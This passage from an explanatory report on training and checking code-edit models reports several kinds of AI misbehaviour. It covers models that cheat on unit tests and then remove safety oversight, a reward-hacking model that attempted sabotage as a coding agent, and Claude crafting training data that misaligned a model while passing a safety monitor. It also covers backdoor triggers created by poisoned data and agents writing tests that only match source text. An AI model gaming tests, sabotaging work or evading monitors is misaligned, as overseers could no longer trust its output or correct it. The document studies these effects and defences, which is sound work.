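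In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is less general than it first appeared. They measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training data in the original model's internal representation. After training, answers tended to be less malicious the further the prompt was from that data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Models that were simply told to be evil didn't show this pattern consistently, which the researchers take as evidence against the persona explanation. The same training content caused about half as much misalignment on average when it was presented as code instead of advice.

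If this is right, a model trained on bad code edits would change most on requests that look like code edits. Such requests give it little chance to express opinions about humanity, so the most likely harm is bad code.

### How common the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on secure and insecure code, and counted only the difference between the two versions. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Three of the open models showed it in one of two training runs, and only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both. Those two models each have more than 200 billion parameters, while many specialised edit models have fewer than 15 billion.

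Small size doesn't reliably protect a model. Li and colleagues found high correlations between distance and malice in models with 14 to 32 billion parameters. After training on insecure code, four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters averaged 28 out of 100 on a harmfulness scale across a broad sample of chat prompts.

Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. Betley and colleagues found a much higher rate on their smaller set of eight questions, and Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the team picked those questions after seeing interesting answers to them. OpenAI measured 17.7% for GPT-4o with 44 questions and a different grading rule. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that such rates can include answers that reflect a loss of ability rather than malice.

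Researchers built a larger test with 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour, and used it with eight open models and 13 harmful training datasets. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers, and these models showed almost no effect. This strongly supports the view that the effect comes from the harmful content rather than from fine-tuning itself. Models with the same overall rate of bad behaviour could still misbehave in very different ways, so a single score is a poor basis for calling a model safe.

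### Remedies

Several remedies reduce the effect a lot:

| Remedy | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Avoided the effect in 5 of 7 cases, with at least 90% of the task learned | Someone must test for misalignment during training |
| Lower the learning rate (GPT-4o) | Removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance | Some misalignment remained |
| Train again on 120 secure answers (GPT-4o) | Cut misaligned answers from 17.7% to 0.1% | Some other bad behaviours didn't fully return to normal |
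| Ask openly for the bad behaviour in the training prompts (GPT-4.1-mini) | Cut misaligned answers from about 20% to 3% | Certain prompts can bring the behaviour back |

The retraining result comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, and Schreiber and Goldstein report the others, citing earlier research for the last one.

The first two results are of limited help for an edit model, because the task in these experiments was writing insecure code, and a model that keeps 90% of its task performance still writes it. Retraining on secure code is more promising. The OpenAI team also retrained the model on good health advice. This removed nearly all the misaligned answers, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than after retraining on secure code.

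### Flawed code in ordinary edit data

Ordinary edit data is very different from 6,000 deliberately insecure answers, but some commits introduce security flaws, and some builds succeed only because a developer removed a check.

The OpenAI team tested something close to this by training GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions that people had written for real projects. Some of the resulting models rambled, and once the researchers excluded those, less than 1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on flawed human work were only slightly more misaligned than models trained on sound human work, and not consistently.

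They also mixed secure and insecure answers written by a model, and even mild misalignment appeared only when about 75% of the answers were insecure. A few bad commits in a training set are therefore unlikely to make an edit model malicious. But the component linked to toxic characters became more active when just 5% of the data was insecure, so the model may start to change before its answers to the test questions show it. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, which tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found that larger models learn harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of bad data.

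A more ordinary risk is that the model learns the flaws themselves. SFT trains it to reproduce an insecure query just as it does any other line. If the test edits come from the same project history, exact match will count the insecure query as correct when the developer wrote it that way. Pass@1 won't catch the flaw unless a test uses a malicious name as input. A team would have to scan the model's edits for security flaws as well as measure its accuracy.

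Cheating during training is another possible cause. The OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that passed unit tests dishonestly, for example by skipping them. The model gave no misaligned answers on the main set of questions. On other tests, it did worse than a model trained on honest solutions:

| Behaviour | Trained on cheating | Trained on honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answers that needed tools it didn't have | 17.8% | 6.6% |
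| Removed safety oversight to meet a goal | 45.7% | 22.9% |

A model trained with RL can learn to cheat without being given dishonest examples, if the reward allows it. The reward for aiXapply compares the whole file with a reference, so the model has few ways to cheat. A repair model rewarded only for passing tests has more ways, especially if it can edit the tests.

### Data that passes inspection

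A company can also have a model screen the training data. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes a prompt that has the model judge, for each row, whether training on many similar rows would contribute to emergent misalignment. Two studies from late 2026 show why such screening isn't enough when someone may have tampered with the data.

Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had Anthropic's model Claude write training data that would misalign a small research model but pass a safety monitor. The monitor resembled one that Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against it and succeeded given enough attempts. Most of the successful data looked nothing like code edits, so it would stand out in a set of merges. A company that buys mixed data or adds general examples to preserve other abilities faces a greater risk.

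Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make poisoned data more harmful. The poisoned examples had little effect on their own, but together with contrasting clean examples they created a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In one experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model, misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, the model behaved about as it had before training.

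A team that approves each source of data separately could therefore miss a problem that arises only when it combines the sources. Testing the finished model is better, but ordinary test cases are unlikely to contain the trigger. Both studies involved deliberate attempts to cause harm, so they don't show that mined edit data creates backdoors by accident. But they give a company reason to know where its training examples come from, particularly if outsiders can contribute to the projects it mines.

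### What the model is able to do

A model that can only output a merged file has few ways to cause harm. Users don't ask it for advice, and a program that checks merges for side effects would catch a malicious change outside the target region as easily as a copying error. A malicious change inside the region is harder to catch, but the snippet still limits what the model should write there.

A model that writes its own patch has more freedom. If a repair model fixed the shop's order search with the insecure query above, the code would run and pass any test that used ordinary names. A security scanner would probably catch this well-known flaw, but it might miss a deleted permission check. A model could make either mistake just because its training data contained similar code, so the team needs the same checks whether or not the model is broadly misaligned.

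The broader effect matters much more if the fine-tuned model also answers developers' questions, because it could then give them harmful advice. Schreiber and Goldstein trained only small adapters instead of the whole model and still found the effect, so using an adapter doesn't prevent it unless the company switches the adapter off for other work.

Tools give a misaligned model more ways to act. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who founded Truthful AI, describes a model at Anthropic that learned to cheat on coding tasks and became more broadly misaligned. When researchers ran it as a coding agent in a real codebase to help with safety research, it attempted sabotage. A model that only merges edits into a file doesn't need to run commands or open other files, so a team can deny it that access.

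## Automatic checks in place of a reviewer

Restricting a model's access limits the harm it can do, but someone or something still has to judge whether its edits are right. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, split a reviewer's job into parts that could be scored automatically. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects helped them define what makes a change fit to merge. The change has to solve the problem, break nothing else, pass the project's build and style checks, come with meaningful tests, touch only what it needs to and follow the codebase's conventions.

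Programs can at least partly check most of the items on this list. The list doesn't cover whether to make the change at all, because the maintainers had already decided that when they wrote the tasks. The reviewer of an ordinary edit may have to decide that too.

### What each check catches

The examples in this table mostly come from the online shop:

| Check | A wrong edit it stops | A wrong edit it lets through |
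|---|---|---|
| Parser | A missing bracket | A merge that loses a whole function |
| Comparison of changed regions | A tax rate miscopied during a merge | A wrong limit on the line the edit was meant to change |
| Compiler | A value of the wrong type | An `(int)` conversion that corrupts large totals |
| Linter | A database query built from raw user input | A deleted permission check |
| Tests | A wrong result for any input they try | `> 45` when the tests only try 20 and 80 |
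| Proof of equivalence | An accidental change of behaviour in a clean-up | A misread request, when the edit is meant to change behaviour |
| Second model | An edit that ignores part of the request | A mistake that both models make |
| Staged release | A crash that affects many users | A small loss on a rare kind of order |

Comparing regions is especially useful for single-step edits, which are small by definition. Lu and colleagues' version can limit which files and how many lines change, and a model can also judge whether the change stays inside one function. A size limit would have blocked the 60-line repair that Zhu and colleagues got from GPT-5.4 for a one-line bug.

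A test provides little evidence that an edit works if it would have passed without the edit. Lu and colleagues therefore run an agent's new tests on the old code and require them to fail. A test with an order of 80 passes both before and after the free-shipping edit, so it doesn't count. A test with an order of exactly 50 counts because it fails on the old code and passes after the edit, but it only confirms that the edit matches the model's own reading of the policy.

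*Mutation analysis* evaluates a whole test suite by automatically planting small bugs in correct code and counting how many the tests catch. *CodeAssay* (2026) uses it instead of *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests run, because coverage is only weakly related to how well tests find faults. In the shop, tests with orders of 20 and 80 run every line of `shipping_cost` but still pass if `>` becomes `>=`. A team could use the share of planted bugs that the tests miss as a first estimate of how many wrong edits they would accept, though the model's real mistakes may be harder to catch.

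A proof of equivalence is the strictest check, but it suits few edits. The prover looks for any input on which the old and new code behave differently. If someone tidied the tax function by changing `order.total * 0.2` to `order.total / 5`, the prover would find that a total of 3 gives 0.6000000000000001 in the old version and 0.6 in the new one. It could also prove that changing the shipping rule affects only orders of exactly 50, but it couldn't determine whether those orders should ship free. No program can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, and provers often fail on code with complicated loops or calls to other systems.

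A staged release gives the new version to a small share of users first and withdraws it if problems appear, as Google did when it moved applications to Arm processors. This works best for faults that are frequent and obvious. Suppose the shop takes 10,000 orders a day, one in 500 comes to exactly 50, and the new version handles 1% of orders. There is an 82% chance that the new version will handle no orders of exactly 50 on the first day. If it does handle one and wrongly ships it free, no error message will appear.

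### How much the tests in EDIT-Bench check

For many edits, tests are the only one of these checks that shows whether the code does what it is supposed to do. *EDIT-Bench* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) pairs real editing requests with tests. The researchers released a free editor extension and recorded requests from 458 programmers, ranging from detailed instructions to "fix this" beside some highlighted lines. The users accepted 2,672 edits. The researchers kept the Python and JavaScript requests, then removed near-duplicates, trivial changes and anything they couldn't test. That left 109 problems, or 540 after they were translated into other human languages.

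Five experienced programmers wrote the tests. The researchers had first tried a coding agent, but it often wrote tests that only checked for particular text in the source code, even when told not to. A company that has a model write the tests for its own edits could run into the same problem, though newer agents may do better.

Claude Sonnet 4 came first of 40 models, passing 64.8% of the problems. As of January 2026, it still led Chi and colleagues' leaderboard, which listed no models from 2026. GPT-5 scored 49.3% on the leaderboard, below the much older GPT-4o at 53.3%, which suggests that the scores depend on more than ability.

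Current models do better on a related benchmark but still fail often. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) tests how well models follow instructions to edit programs that generate 3D objects. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 passed every check on 69.9% of tasks and GPT-6.1-sol on 69.1%. Opus 5.5's success rate ranged from 52.5% to 96.5% depending on the type of edit.

There is little evidence yet that fine-tuning substantially improves scores on EDIT-Bench. Wizwand's *Code Editing on EditBench Core set*, a tracker of published scores, lists a fine-tuned version of the open model QwQ-32B at 53.7% and the original at 50.9%, a difference of three of the 108 core problems.

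Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, examined whether such scores can be trusted. They started with a survey of 180 code benchmarks, added EDIT-Bench, and looked for those that test general editing with instructions written by people. Only EDIT-Bench and CanItEdit, the set of handwritten tasks by Cassano and colleagues, met their criteria. They then ran the tests and recorded which lines of code each one used:

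| | CanItEdit | EDIT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 105 | 108 |
| Median tests per problem | 13 | 4 |
| Median share of the file that the tests run | 100% | 40% |
| Creators confirmed that the tests fail before the edit and pass after it | Yes | No |

EDIT-Bench has no reference answers, so Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur measured test coverage on models' passing edits instead, which they could do for 91 problems. In 39 of these, the tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines, but in 35 of the 39 they checked the edit in another way, for example by inspecting the source code. The tests were clearly inadequate for only four problems.

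The bigger weakness is that the tests often check only the requested change. Of the test suites for the 39 problems, 59% would not have detected an unrelated change elsewhere in the file. In one problem, the model must add dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count those layers, so an edit could also change the size of the network's filters and still pass.

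Models do make such changes. In another problem, where the task was to add a `save_table` method, five of the 12 best models also removed the existing `print_table` method.

The audit shows that bad edits could pass, but not how many did. The 59% is approximate because a model labelled what each test covered. Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite one study that measured the effect on HumanEval, a benchmark for writing new functions. Stronger tests lowered the pass rates of several leading models by 19% to 29%, but those models were from 2023 or earlier.

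Other tests rejected good edits. All 40 models failed the same 15 EDIT-Bench problems, and 11 of those problems were faulty. One test passes only if a function accepts that 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² equals 5, when it equals 7. Another requires the exact text `traceback.format_exc()` and rejects a standard way of logging the same error. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes a similar problem with tests taken from pull requests, which may be too strict because each was written for one particular change.

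Faulty tasks don't always distort the average score. *CodeAssay* reports defects in 87 of its 138 original tasks, but an audit changed the average score only from 91.0% to 91.2%. Some models' scores changed more than others'.

Both editing benchmarks also cover a narrow range of work. Over 90% of their problems are in Python, and none involves documentation, build settings or routine maintenance. Those kinds of change made up 31.4% of people's pull requests in the data Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur used for comparison, and they include many of the edits a company might most want to automate.

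### Trying again until the tests pass

In *SAFEdit*, Tarshish, Gafniel and colleagues (2026) tried to improve results on EDIT-Bench by giving the model feedback from tests. Their system uses GPT-4.1 in three roles. A planner lists the required changes without writing code, an editor makes them as literally as possible, and a verifier runs the tests. If any fail, a program turns the error log into a short report with the expected and actual results, and the editor tries again, up to three times.

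SAFEdit passed 68.6% of its tasks, compared with 64.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, the best single model. But Sonnet 4 had one attempt and no feedback from the tests. SAFEdit passed only 51.2% on its first attempt. It gained the other 17.4 points by retrying with feedback from the same tests that determined its score, and that feedback included the expected answers.

The two systems were also tested on different sets of tasks. Tarshish and colleagues removed 95 of the 540 tasks, including 40 with problems such as broken tests or missing software. Sonnet 4 passed about 350 of the 540. If it had failed all 40 of the faulty ones, excluding those 40 would raise its score to 70%, above SAFEdit's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that three roles work better than one strong model.

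A better comparison is with a single agent that also used GPT-4.1 and could run the same tests. It passed 60.0%, which suggests that the planning and the clearer feedback helped. But the 445 tasks are only 89 problems, each in five languages, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

When no one reviews the edits, retrying carries risks that the pass rate doesn't measure. A wrong test can push the model towards wrong code. To pass the faulty sum-of-squares test, for example, the model would have to break a correct function. Each retry also gives a bad edit another chance to pass. Tarshish and colleagues report that SAFEdit never broke existing behaviour, but they looked for this only in tasks that failed, so their count would miss an edit that passed and broke something untested.

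A team could reduce this problem by hiding some tests from the editor and running them only once, at the end. If the edit failed them, the system would stop and leave the case to a person.

### Whether maintainers would merge the result

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) directly compares tests with people's judgement. METR, which evaluates AI systems, hired four maintainers from three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches. Five models dating from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote the patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues with tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

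The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR used this rate as a baseline to adjust the models' results. After the adjustment, the models' success rates were on average 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the maintainers accepted about 37% of the AI patches that passed.

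Some of those rejected patches broke other code or didn't fix the issue, but others were only too long or ignored the project's conventions. When nobody reviews the edits, a wordy patch matters much less than one that doesn't work. The models also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer would. Agents wrote these patches, so they aren't single-step edits, but many of the tasks were small, with human fixes averaging about 17 changed lines.

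The tests rarely rejected good patches here. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 issues and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue.

An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), used 18 larger tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the 15 patches that METR's staff reviewed was ready to merge. The human versions of those changes averaged over 500 lines. Single-step edits are smaller, which leaves less room for such problems.

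FrontierCode gives a more recent example of what tests can miss. The task was to send every warning in a program through one new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the others directly to the error output. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go to the file, and the rest would still go to the error output. The maintainer's rules block this patch, although it behaves correctly today.

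In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 34.3% on FrontierCode's 100 main tasks. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% in October, on a revised version. A patch scores zero if it breaks any rule that a maintainer would insist on. The revised version also gives zero to runs that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. Acceptable patches can still lose marks for style, so the share that a maintainer would merge is at least as high as the score.

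Snorkel AI (2026) also scores good coding practice separately on its own benchmark. On tests of behaviour alone, Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks on the first attempt in July 2026.

### A second model as the reviewer

A second model can read the request as well as the code, so it might notice problems that tests miss. It can also object to edits that are fine. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) looked at 195 cases in which a model had rejected a Python program that the benchmark counted as correct. The researchers ran the model's proposed fix and the original program on generated inputs to see whether they behaved differently:

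| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The programs gave different results | 117 |
| The programs behaved the same on every input | 39 |
| The fix failed a test or crashed where the original ran | 23 |
| The comparison was inconclusive | 16 |

When the two programs gave different outputs for a valid input, the fix usually matched the written requirement. The model had therefore found real faults, of the kind a reviewer is meant to catch, in some programs that had passed their tests.

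Its fixes were less reliable when the program was already correct. Of the fixes to programs that still counted as correct after a closer look, 28.9% failed or didn't run, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. It therefore seems safer to let a second model block an edit than rewrite it. Any rewritten edit has to go through all the checks again.

Letting the reviewer run code doesn't guarantee a good decision either. In a small trial, an agent acting as the reviewer usually ran its own rewrite instead of the program it was reviewing. This tested whether the rewrite worked, but not whether the fault the agent had reported was real.

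### Readability, which no program can confirm

Some edits have no automatic check for their intended result. An edit meant to make code easier to read should leave its behaviour unchanged, which tests or an equivalence proof can help confirm. Neither measures readability, and programs that rate it agree only weakly with developers' judgments.

In 2023, Vitale and colleagues fine-tuned T5, a small language model, on commits whose messages mentioned improving readability. They reported that the model reproduced the developer's edit exactly in 21% of cases, and that about 80% of its other edits also made the code more readable.

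*Revisiting code readability improvement with LLMs* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) found that the original study's 21% was badly inflated. That study had split the commits at random, so edits from one project could appear in both the training and the test data. Developers often repeat the same clean-up throughout a project, which let the model score well by repeating what it had seen. When each project's edits were kept in either the training or the test data, even newer models with up to 7 billion parameters, compared with T5's 60 million, matched the developer's edit at most 1.4% of the time.

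The new test was also harder, because the models had to edit whole methods instead of blocks of at most ten lines. The random split may therefore not explain the whole drop. Jiang and colleagues also split their merging data at random, but a merging model copies code from the snippet, so learning a project's conventions helps it less.

Exact match was a poor measure of edit quality. Fine-tuning raised it slightly, but people who inspected the edits preferred those from the same model without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's edits were slightly worse than the developers' own, while those from the untuned model and GPT-4.1 were better. Training the model to imitate ordinary commits seems to have made its edits worse.

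The fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model changed the code's behaviour in 16.2% of the edits that people inspected, compared with 11.4% for the untuned version. Without further checks, a thousand readability edits could contain more than a hundred that change what the program does. A team could catch some of them with tests, but someone would still have to decide whether the remaining edits were improvements.

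### What already goes in unread

Formatting is the easiest case, because an ordinary program can do it and check the result. Black, a formatter for Python, compares the structure of the code before and after formatting, and does not save the file if the two versions differ in any way that matters.

Dependency updates, which replace a library with a newer version, are riskier. Bots such as Renovate can merge them automatically if the tests pass. Broken builds are easy to catch, but malicious code in a new version might pass every test. Some teams wait several days before accepting a new version so other users have time to discover such problems.

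Spotify and Google merge many scripted changes without a person reading each one, and Meta's RADAR system does the same for AI-written changes that meet its rules.

Many smaller projects may have no formal policy. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests written by AI agents and merged in May and early June 2026. It included only projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark. No human reviewer appeared on 44.3% of the pull requests. The share with a reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor, though some of these groups must be small.

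The developers who ran the agent may still have checked the other 44.3% before merging, without leaving a review on GitHub. OpenAI's Codex had a median time to merge of 11 minutes, which is long enough to read a short edit but probably not a large one.

### Whether routine edits need a reader

People who want to drop review for routine edits can point out that reviewers are inconsistent. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches their projects had already accepted. The maintainers lacked the usual automated tests, and some of the code was old, but part of the disagreement must come from personal judgement. Human authors make mistakes too, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur cite a 2011 study in which 14.8% to 24.4% of people's bug fixes introduced new faults.

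Waiting for a reviewer also takes time. In a discussion of METR's results, *Are LLMs not getting better?*, one developer describes automatically merging every AI-written change to a one-person project and dealing with problems later. The code is worse, but the work goes faster. That can be sensible when the same person wrote the request, uses the program and suffers from any mistakes. A shop with thousands of customers has more to lose, and its developers may not be the first to notice a fault.

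Fast rollback also helps only if somebody notices the problem before other code comes to depend on the edit.

Reviewers can also catch edits that correctly carry out a mistaken request. If the person who wrote a comment misunderstood the shipping policy, a model could follow the comment exactly and write a test that confirms the mistake. A reviewer who knows the policy might notice. This check matters more for bug reports and reviewers' comments, where the model has to work out what people want, than for merges or lint fixes, where a person or another program has already decided what the edit should do.

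Review also helps people stay familiar with the code. A developer who has never read a function will take longer to fix it when it fails. Skipping review of one renamed variable makes little difference to that familiarity, and skimming the two-hundredth copy of the same edit probably teaches a reviewer nothing. But if models change the code every day and nobody reads the changes, the team's knowledge will gradually go out of date. Reading a weekly summary of the unreviewed changes might preserve some of it, and would take much less time than reviewing each one.
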